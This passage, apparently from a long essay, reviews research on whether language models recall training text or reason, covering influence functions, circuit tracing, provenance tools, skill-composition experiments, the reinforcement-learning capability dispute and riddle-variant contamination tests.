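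For 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, the 500 most influential documents included one that stated the answer, sometimes in Spanish or Portuguese. For the reasoning questions, this happened twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Ruis and colleagues did find documents in the sample that contained answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents did not rank among the most influential.

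The documents that did rank highly for reasoning tended to show how to do the calculation. For every slope question given to the larger model, the top 100 included a document that gave the procedure in mathematics or code. One was a JavaScript function containing the line m = (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly lacked this overlap, as did control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. After Ruis and colleagues adjusted for the amount of information in each answer, individual documents also had less influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones.

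One result counts against the view that reasoning draws on a wider range of sources than factual recall does. For the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a somewhat larger share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times in training to retain it, which would spread the influence on factual questions over more documents, but they allow that the result may be noise. They also concede that their sample was a small fraction of the training data. It may have missed rare documents that were decisive for reasoning. That is hard to believe for subtraction and multiplication with small numbers, but it would be a serious possibility for an obscure lemma.

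There is also some doubt about the method itself, because the formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the penalty, and developers usually stop before then. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions under controlled conditions. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences that had a particular property, such as containing a reflexive ("the boy hurt himself"). For the cases that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property itself. This is a reason to trust the broad contrast in Ruis and colleagues' results more than the ranking of any one document. Ruis and colleagues also ran their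 own check, in which they removed the most influential documents from the data for a later stage of training and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

The study is good evidence that models don't do simple mathematics by looking up stored answers. It isn't evidence against the assembly claim, because other people published the slope formula too. A model that applies the formula to new numbers has at most adapted a known method.

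### Tracing an answer inside the model

Other researchers study what happens inside a model between question and answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for the Dallas question with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. A model's units are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes how to build a replacement model that roughly reproduces the original's calculations using "features", which often correspond to a single recognisable concept. The researchers could then graph which features activated which others.

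In the graph, the features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", led to "Austin". Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only been recalling a stored sentence about Dallas and Austin, it would still have answered "Austin". But the graph also contained a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model was recalling an association and joining two facts at the same time, so even one word of output may not come from recall or reasoning alone.

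Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the cases they published are the successes. But the Dallas result is not limited to one company's model, since *ADAG* (2026) reports that researchers have found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model uses the same parts of its weights to recite and to reason. Any small change to the weights is a step in some direction. In some directions, a small step makes the model worse at nearly all text, because those directions carry mechanisms that many texts share. In others, a step harms only a few passages and hardly changes the model's average performance. Merullo and colleagues removed this second kind of direction from three layers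 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and tested what it could still do.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Recitation nearly disappeared while logical reasoning was almost untouched, so the two depend largely on different structures. The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether it lost memorised sums or a fragile mechanism for exact calculation that few other tasks use. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

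### How far this applies to the models of 2026

All of these experiments used models smaller or older than the ones now solving research problems. The capacity argument applies best to the newer models because it depends only on the sizes of the model file and the training set, although outsiders can't do the calculation when a company keeps its model's size secret. Within their capacity, larger models usually retain more exact text, as the work on books showed, so a frontier model may recite much text that a 7-billion-parameter model would not.

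The finding about procedures probably holds for larger models too, since Ruis and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models relied on documents more abstractly related to the output than smaller models did. The trend may be different for factual questions. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that the most influential documents do not always state the fact in question, but do so more often as models grow.

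Extrapolating from these studies to research-level proofs is risky for two reasons. Ruis and colleagues examined only pre-training, whereas reinforcement learning has also shaped the weights of current reasoning models. The tasks, such as a two-step question about Texas or a sum with small numbers, were also much simpler than a proof that takes many pages, and none of the studies traced a research-level solution to its sources. They show that a model can store methods and join facts without having stored the answer, which makes it plausible that a larger model does the same in a proof, but they cannot show that it did so in any particular proof.

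### Remembering a paper and looking it up

Merullo and colleagues' table also shows why it matters whether a system had access to a search engine. Their edit damaged the model's memory for facts but hardly affected its ability to use text in its input. A search puts a paper's text into the input, so the capacity of the weights no longer limits what the model can use. DeepSeek's model accepts a million tokens, enough for 50 papers of 20,000 tokens each. The model can quote a paper it finds word for word, even if the paper appeared after training or training left almost no trace of it.

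If a system could search, arguing that the model could not have memorised an obscure lemma does little to show that it derived the lemma itself. Even if the developer releases the search log, the log may not show whether a listed paper supplied the central step or nothing at all. Turning off the search tool makes the test cleaner, although the model may still have memorised the solution during training.

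### Matching words and matching ideas

When the training text is public, anyone can check a model's output against it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this across trillions of tokens. Barmina and colleagues, who made their own version, describe how it works. For each token of the output, the program finds the longest run starting there that also appears word for word in the training text. It keeps the runs made of the rarest tokens, about 20 for an output of 400 tokens, and retrieves documents that contain them.

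Other measures reduce the comparison to a single number. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. N-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in the training data. A twelve-word sentence contains eight runs of five words, so if six of them are absent from the training data, its novelty at that length is 75%. The Creativity Index, from *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), estimates how much of a text someone could piece together from snippets on the web. For each length *n*, it measures the proportion of the text's words that appear in runs found nowhere in the reference collection, then adds these proportions over all lengths from some minimum. If the proportions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for runs of five, six and seven words, those lengths contribute 1.6. A text copied entirely from the collection scores zero.

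These tools are good at finding copied wording, but they can miss borrowed content after very slight changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which only the variable names had changed. Each new name broke a run of matching tokens, and for snippets longer than 15 tokens the tool scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source first. Translation breaks every run, so word matching would also have missed the Spanish and Portuguese documents that Ruis and colleagues found behind English answers.

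Borrowed ideas are even easier to disguise in mathematics. The tiler's first proof works by colouring the floor like a chessboard and counting the black and white squares. Someone could instead number the rows and columns, add the two numbers for each square, and count the odd and even sums. This is the same proof, but it need not share a single phrase with the first, so a matching tool would probably report it as original. The tool can just as easily flag an original proof as copied, because original proofs are full of stock phrases such as "it suffices to show that". It would also rate a string of random words as almost entirely novel. Recognising a borrowed idea takes a reader who understands both texts, so a literature audit of a solved problem still depends on specialists.

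## How a model combines known methods into a new solution

A model that has stored thousands of methods still has to choose the few that a problem needs and combine them. A reasoning model does this in the intermediate text it writes before answering. A school-level problem illustrates the steps: prove that *n*⁵ − *n* is divisible by 30 for every whole number *n*.

The solver first breaks the problem up. Since 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, it is enough to prove divisibility by 2, by 3 and by 5 separately. Then it proposes methods. Factoring gives *n*⁵ − *n* = (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1)(*n*² + 1), and among any three consecutive numbers at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3, which settles 2 and 3. The same idea would settle 5 if there were five consecutive numbers, but the last factor is *n*² + 1 and not (*n* − 2)(*n* + 2), so the solver has to backtrack. It can then adapt the expression until the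 idea fits. Because *n*² + 1 = (*n* − 2)(*n* + 2) + 5,

*n*⁵ − *n* = (*n* − 2)(*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) + 5(*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1),

and 5 divides both terms. Finally the solver checks a case. For *n* = 3 the left side is 240 and the right side is 120 + 120.

Every fact in this proof is in textbooks, and rewriting *n*² + 1 only serves to make one of those facts apply. Research proofs need the same work on a larger scale. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) lists three parts of this work: choosing the relevant lemmas, putting them in a valid order and keeping track of which claims depend on which.

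Models can do each step badly, including the backtracking. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, on generated mathematics problems. In about 38% of its wrong answers at the easiest level, the model had reached the right answer and then replaced it. In other cases it went from one wrong answer to the next. The model was also asked to find the rank of matrices, which takes long but routine calculation. As the matrices got larger, the share of its text spent calculating fell from about 65% to below 40%, and the model guessed instead. The calculations it did write down were mostly correct.

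### Choosing the right set

Suppose a solver knows 1,000 methods and a problem needs three of them. Order doesn't matter here, so there are (1,000 × 999 × 998) / 6 = 166,167,000 possible sets. Trying them all at one minute each would take about 316 years, and much longer if the methods need adapting before they fit. Finding the right set is most of the task. This is the same kind of count as Weitzman's pairs, with three ingredients instead of two.

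Once a model has read the problem, it gives a much higher probability to methods that tend to occur in similar texts, rather than working through such a list. This ranking is a mechanical version of what Poincaré called discernment. If the three right methods are among the 20 most probable, only 1,140 sets of three remain, and checking them at a minute each would take 19 hours.

However, the ranking can exclude a method that the solution needs. If one of the three methods comes from a distant field and the model ranks it 90th, a shortlist of 20 will omit it, while a shortlist of 100 will include it but allow 161,700 possible sets of three. The most surprising combinations therefore take the most attempts to find, which gives an advantage to a solver that can make many attempts.

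All three methods in this example are public, but someone who knows them all still has to rule out more than 166 million wrong sets. This is a problem for the insight claim, which assumes that combining published methods is the easy part.

### Many attempts and a reliable check

If one attempt has a probability *p* of producing a correct proof, *k* independent attempts produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 2%, the chance of at least one correct proof is 73% after 64 attempts and 98% after 200.

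Making many attempts helps only if somebody can tell which one is correct. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of being correct, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including at least one correct proof, but picking one at random still gives only a 2% chance of success. A checker that makes no mistakes, as Lean is meant to be, raises that to the full 73%. A slightly unreliable checker is much less useful on hard problems. Suppose it passes every correct proof and 1% of wrong ones. If 2% of attempts are correct, then out of 10,000 attempts it passes 200 correct proofs and 98 wrong ones. If only one attempt in 10,000 is correct, it passes that one and about 100 wrong ones.

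Checking a proof step by step improves the odds even more. Suppose a proof has five steps, and the model gets each right one time in ten. A complete attempt succeeds one time in 100,000. If the model can check each step before moving on, it needs ten attempts per step on average, or 50 in all. But someone has to know which intermediate statements to aim for, and finding those may be the hardest part of the problem.

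Copies of one model also aren't independent, because they share the same weights and tend to miss the same ideas. On one type of counting problem, Sun and colleagues found that dozens of attempts brought the success rate of leading models close to 100% at the easier levels. At the sixth level no attempt succeeded, although in one example a standard method would have needed to track only 36 intermediate results. More attempts don't help if *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero or close to it.

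OpenAI ran up to 64 GPT-5.6 Sol agents at once on the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory. A graph is a set of points joined by edges. The conjecture states that any graph has a collection of loops that together use every edge exactly twice, unless the graph has an edge whose removal would cut part of it off. For example, the loops around a cube's six faces together use each of its 12 edges twice. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the proof needed surprisingly few new ideas and combined methods that people had already tried. The agents could communicate, so the simple formula for independent attempts doesn't apply. Letting several agents work together is also a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references.

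### Experiments on combining skills

It is hard to establish what a model had seen before it produced a research proof. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which elements the model must combine, or by inventing those elements.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) lists 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring Q from P and "if P, then Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. In each test, the model received *k* skills and one topic, all drawn at random, and had to illustrate every skill in a text of about *k* − 1 sentences on that topic. When given four skills and the topic of duelling, GPT-4 wrote a duellist's boast that calls the fight "this dance with steel" and says his victory is as certain as an object's fall. The researchers needed more than seven minutes per question when they tried the four-skill version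 themselves.

They then estimated how many of these combinations the training data could have contained. Let *p*ₛ be the average share of sentences or short passages that show a given skill, *p*ₜ the share on a given topic, and L the number of passages in the data. If skills occur independently of one another, the expected number of passages with a particular set of *k* skills and a particular topic is

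*p*ₛᵏ × *p*ₜ × L.

Yu and colleagues left out the 17 most common skills and used a public collection of web text to estimate that *p*ₛ was at most 0.0144, *p*ₜ at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion. For five skills, the formula gives about 0.07, so GPT-4's training data could have covered at most 7% of the combinations. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%. Even if it had seen all of that 7% and earned full marks on every one, the other five percentage points, or about 40% of its successes, came from combinations it had never seen. For six skills, the training data could have covered only about 0.1% of the combinations and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all its successes were on new combinations.

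The argument has weak points. The researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills, GPT-4 graded its own answers (with spot checks by people), and each score is the best of three attempts. GPT-4's training data was also secret, so the researchers had to use the public collection as a substitute. But the margin for six skills is so large that moderate errors would not eliminate it. The result is good evidence that even a 2023 model could combine skills in ways that were absent from its training data. The test requires only a loose combination, though. A metaphor can appear beside a red herring without contributing to it, whereas a lemma in a proof must establish exactly what the next step requires.

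*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) tested models on tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as multiplying long numbers and solving logic puzzles. Models that managed short cases failed on longer ones. The paper concluded that the models were often matching fragments of calculations from training instead of following a general procedure, and argued that small errors build up over a long series of steps. The study is now mostly of historical interest because it predates reasoning models, which can detect a mistake and go back.

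OMEGA (2025), which Dziri co-wrote, tests three kinds of generalisation separately and names them after Boden's categories. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems of one kind at a time, then tested it on related problems it had not seen.

| Kind | Example of training | Example of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Counting rectangles in an octagon | Counting them in a 12-sided figure | Clear gains, which faded at higher difficulty |
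| Compositional | Common factors of whole numbers; roots of polynomials | Common factors of polynomials | Little gain, even when the model had mastered both skills |
| Transformative | Counting words case by case | Counting words where the cases become unmanageable | Near zero in most settings |

The exploratory gains varied widely by task. On one kind of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 30% to 83% on puzzles harder than any in the training set. For common factors of whole numbers, training on easy problems raised accuracy from 6% to 10% one level up and did not raise it two levels further up.

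In one of the transformative problems, the solver has *n* − 1 copies each of three letters and must count the words of length *n*. Working through the cases becomes unmanageable as *n* grows. It is quicker to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat one letter *n* times, which for *n* = 5 gives 243 − 3 = 240. This changes the approach, but to a standard technique explained in any textbook on counting. The test therefore measures whether a model will drop a practised method for another known one, which it could do without producing a new concept.

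The compositional result also doesn't hold for every kind of problem. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a similar experiment with computer programs that simulate moving objects. After training on separate features, such as a rotating box and a moving box, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined them, compared with almost none before training. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that the results differ because programs combine by joining modules, while OMEGA's problems require new reasoning steps to connect the two skills. As with OMEGA, the model still solved almost none of the transformative problems, which called for a different kind of solution.

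### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything that it could not already do, or only helps it do more reliably what it sometimes did before. They usually test this with a measure called pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. To estimate it, a researcher collects *n* attempts at a problem, of which *c* are correct, and calculates

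pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* are all wrong. With ten attempts, two of them correct, and *k* = 3, it is 56/120, so pass@3 is about 53%. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

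For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

A base model could have solved some of these problems by guessing a number. Yue and colleagues therefore read its solutions to the hardest competition problems it had solved, and found at least one with sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. They concluded that reinforcement learning made the model find its existing solutions more efficiently but taught it no fundamentally new reasoning. By contrast, training a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one let it solve more problems even at large *k*.

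How much this shows depends on what counts as an existing ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could not solve the problem in any number of attempts. Taken literally, that standard is almost impossible to meet, because a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and they base their argument on realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. If a base model would write a certain proof once in a billion attempts and the trained model writes it once in ten, then by the literal standard training has only made an existing solution more likely, even though nobody could in practice have got the proof from the base model.

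Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built a test on which the base model would rarely succeed. They invented names for 25 functions that change strings of text and taught a model with 8 billion parameters what each one did. One function, func_15, puts «» around every character, and another, func_16, removes repeated neighbours. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives "«a»«b»", but the opposite order gives "«a»«a»«b»", so the model has to apply the functions in the right order. Because the names were meaningless, the model could not have learned the answers from the web.

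The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that nested two functions, and tested it on functions it had never seen nested. Its accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three nested functions, and from 1% to 15% on four. Training on single functions left both near zero, as did training the model to imitate its own correct answers to the two-function problems, without reinforcement learning. With five nested functions, the trained model's lead over the base model grew from about four percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. With one or two functions, the lead shrank with more attempts, as in their study. Yuan and colleagues think earlier tests mostly used problems that base models could already solve, which gave the models little incentive to learn anything new.

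This experiment bears directly on the insight claim because the model had to learn to combine functions separately from learning what each one did. Before the second stage of training, it had already learned every function, but in more than half of its errors it ignored the nesting altogether, for instance by applying only one function. After training on two-function problems, it no longer made that mistake, and most of its remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong.

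The ability also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After composition training on strings alone, models that knew the basics of the game improved from about 17% to 35% accuracy with three numbers, while models that did not know them failed completely. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown itself and found that the models could reuse partial solutions in expressions whose structure was new to them. The models learned balanced expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) before deeply nested ones.

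### What the work of 2026 adds

Yuan and colleagues started from a model trained on the web, whose training data must have included many nested functions in ordinary code. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on strings of letters. The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter, one step at a time, using rules such as replacing *ae* with *c* and *bc* with *a*. Some strings needed more steps than fit into the 256 tokens the model could write, unless it took a shortcut such as turning *bae* straight into *a*. The data in its first stage of training contained no such shortcuts, and its reward depended on the final letter and the layout of the answer, not on whether each step followed the rules.

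On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, mostly with shortcuts that were valid under the rules. The researchers repeated the experiment on logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model. After training, it solved 57 of 160 problems that it had rarely solved before training, even in 1,024 attempts. In seven of nine cases, it also correctly applied a simplification that training had neither shown nor required. However, the output limit created the difficulty. With more room, the base model might have solved some of these problems the slow way, so the experiment is better evidence that the model learned new shortcuts than that it solved problems that had been beyond it in principle.

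*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), published a month earlier, suggests the opposite. The study used arithmetic in a disguised number system with 11 elements. Some models were taught to work forwards from the start of a problem, some backwards from the result, and some both ways. During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the models that knew both methods learned which one suited each problem and reached at least 95% accuracy. Those that knew only one levelled off at about 60% or 50% and did not learn the other.

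These two findings can be reconciled. In the first experiment, the shortcuts compressed steps that the model could already take in sequence. They emerged only if early training had shown such steps following one another; training on the same number of isolated steps did not produce them. In the second experiment, the missing method was an entirely different procedure. Reinforcement learning seems able to chain and compress methods a model already has, but there is much less evidence that it can supply a different kind of method.

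Reinforcement learning also needs some early success. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the scores are the same and there is no successful attempt to reinforce. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models that went straight into reinforcement learning on strings with four nested functions stayed below 3%. Models first trained on worked examples of composition reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised them to about 50%. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar benefit in ordinary mathematics from joining problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. Training on pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

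Improving each step of a solution can produce what looks like a new ability. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it completes all ten about 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes this to be how reinforcement learning creates lines of reasoning that the base model did not have. A critic could describe the same change as making existing steps more reliable, and both descriptions would be accurate.

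Training can also destroy abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but as training went on, it lost the ability to solve more and more of the others. The average that Yue and colleagues measured can therefore fall even while a model is learning to solve new problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that the problems at risk are those a model solves only occasionally, for which many attempts and a good checker are most valuable.

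The February review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) called the dispute unresolved but suggested that the effect depends on how close a problem is to the limit of the base model's ability. The later experiments are consistent with this. All of them used models far smaller than the ones that prove open conjectures, and many used invented tasks, so they show what this kind of training can do but not how much it contributed to any particular proof. The dispute also matters less to the assembly claim than it might seem, because even in the experiments most favourable to reinforcement learning, the model built its solutions by recombining parts it already had.

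### What "only interpolate" could mean

Critics often make a related point, that models only interpolate between examples they have seen. On his podcast, Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll said the AI researcher François Chollet thinks that language models have in effect memorised a great many things and can interpolate between them, which lets them score well on current measures of intelligence (transcript on Carroll's website, Preposterous Universe).

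In geometry, a new point is a case of interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the existing points, and of extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those points. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a filled triangle. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with data of more than 100 dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside the hull of the training examples.

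A rough calculation shows why. To lie inside the hull, a new point must at least lie between the smallest and largest training values on every coordinate. With 1,000 training examples, the chance of this on one coordinate is 999/1,001, or about 99.8%. A black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 coordinates. If they were independent, the chance of the point falling within the range on all of them would be about two in a billion, and the hull is a good deal smaller than the box formed by these ranges. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the more general reason that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface.

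By this definition, the claim that models only interpolate is false. But image classifiers that nobody thought intelligent also extrapolated when they recognised a cat in a new photograph, so we can't infer much about a model's capability from this result.

Chollet's view, as Carroll describes it, may be that a model's answers lie between known ones in some abstract space, such as one whose dimensions stand for ideas. It doesn't seem to be about pixels or convex hulls. But whether an answer lies between known ones in an abstract space depends on how one chooses the dimensions. If one dimension stands for colouring arguments and another for theorems about matching workers with jobs, the tiler's proof, which used both, could count as a point between them. Every recombination, including Poincaré's, would then be interpolation by definition.

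The claim that models stay within the range of their training can be tested once critics specify in what respect. Yuan and colleagues trained models on two nested functions, and the models then handled four. OMEGA's model solved harder logic puzzles than those it was trained on, but mostly failed when a problem called for a different approach. A model can therefore extrapolate in one respect and not in another, so the strongest version of the critics' claim is that models never go beyond the concepts in their training data.

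### Patel's question

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in a question reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), asked why systems that had memorised almost all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that a cure follows. Many people found this doubt about recombination hard to answer.

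In reply, the blog post says its author joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but that this was less clear by 2025. It also says Patel had received no good answers.

The experiments on composition suggest a better explanation. Yuan and colleagues' model had learned every function but did not account for the nesting, because its training had never rewarded it for combining functions. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people have written, which cannot include a connection that nobody has made. The number of possible connections is also a problem, since a million facts form about 500 billion pairs and a model that answers one question at a time has no occasion to go through them. In medicine, a connection must also be tested. Swanson's idea about fish oil needed a trial before anyone could call it a discovery, and a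 model in a chat window cannot run one.

By the end of 2026, Patel's premise was out of date. The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture connected existing methods in a way that specialists had missed for about 50 years, and OpenAI's October release contained hundreds of further results. The joke about not having asked was also partly right. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most of OpenAI's prompt was meant to get the model to put in the effort. It told the model to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up, and not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved. Sutherland expects that more problems thought to be hard will turn out to have easy solutions that models can find.

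Some sceptics now object instead that models may be unable to form radically new concepts. Masley raises this possibility in *ai can obviously create new knowledge*, while agreeing that models can combine very different pieces of information into a great deal of new knowledge. Patel had asked only for new connections, which is a less demanding test.

His question remains partly open, though, because the person he imagined would notice the cure without being asked. OpenAI chose the conjecture, told the model to prove it and told it how long to keep trying. The proof is therefore evidence that a model can find a connection on request, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would notice one by itself.

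## Tests that separate recall from reasoning

When Yuan and colleagues invented functions and taught a small model to nest them, they knew that no answer could have come from the web. Outsiders can't be sure of this with commercial models, whose training text is secret. A high score on a published test may reflect skill or contamination, which means that the test's problems or answers were in the training data. To distinguish the two, researchers can change a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong, use problems whose solutions nobody has published, or train a model only on text older than the discovery they want it to make.

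Contamination is a matter of degree. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe a spectrum from the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, the model reproduces a solution that is already in print. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Changed or unpublished problems can expose a model that reproduces finished solutions. They can't show that a model worked without published methods, so they do little to test the assembly claim.

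### Changing a familiar problem

A variant test changes a detail of a familiar problem that affects the answer, while keeping the rest of the wording, the structure and, ideally, the difficulty the same. If a model was relying on recall, its score should fall sharply on the changed version, and many of its wrong answers should be correct answers to the original.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of ordinary tasks, such as by asking models to add in base 9, where 27 + 62 makes 100 because you carry at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 and other models of the time did much worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. The researchers also asked separate questions to check that the models had understood the new rules. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned school word problems into templates and filled in new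 names and numbers. Scores fell when the numbers changed, and fell by up to 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. For example, when a problem mentioned that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average, some models subtracted five from the total. Both studies are dated, since nearly all the models they tested came before reasoning models.

It is tempting to calculate from such results how much a model recalled. Suppose a model scores 95% on the original problems and 70% on the variants. Let *r* be the share of originals that it answers from memory. If recall never errs, and the model solves the remaining originals as often as it solves the variants, then

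0.95 = *r* + 0.70 × (1 − *r*),

which gives *r* = 0.25 / 0.30, or about 83%.

But the calculation assumes that the variants are no harder than the originals. If they are harder, the model might have solved 90% of the originals without any memory of them, and *r* would then be 0.05 / 0.10, or 50%. If it could have solved 94%, *r* is about 17%, and at 95% it is zero, because difficulty then explains the whole gap. Nobody can observe how well the model would have done on the originals without its memory, so the estimate is unreliable unless there is other evidence about how much harder the variants are.

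Giving the same problems to people can provide such evidence. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item ten times. A hundred adults each answered three original riddles and three altered ones, and the researchers discarded answers from people who already knew the riddle.

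| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the altered versions much easier, so difficulty is unlikely to explain why the models did worse on them. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if the riddle still contained a trick. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to complete the text word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they had memorized better, but less likely to solve the altered versions of those riddles.

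This is good evidence that memory contributed to the high scores on the originals, but not of how much. The formula above would give a recalled share of about 69%. That estimate is too high if the remembered trick misled models that could otherwise have solved the altered riddles, and too low if the altered riddles are easier for models, as they are for people.

All nine models ran without extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. This left a model almost no room to revise its answer if it first missed that the cowboy left on a different day. The results therefore describe only immediate answers and can't be extended to the reasoning models that prove theorems. Even without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the altered riddles literally, while each of the other eight models treated them as trick questions in more than a third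 of its answers.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning models have a milder form of the problem. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered hard competition problems so that the original solution method no longer worked, and the accuracy of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, fell by about 16 percentage points. The objection about difficulty also applies here, because problems that the standard method can't solve are usually harder for people too.

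A falling score can also have causes other than recall. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys work in which models changed their answers because of the order of information, the framing of a question or irrelevant details. A model might be misled by the remark about small kiwis without having seen the original problem. Fascendini and colleagues also consider the objection that looking for a trick is reasonable if nearly every text that reads like a riddle contains one. They reply that the model has still failed to check whether this one does. Their human results support this reply, because people saw the same wording and looked for a trick in only 11.6% of the altered riddles.

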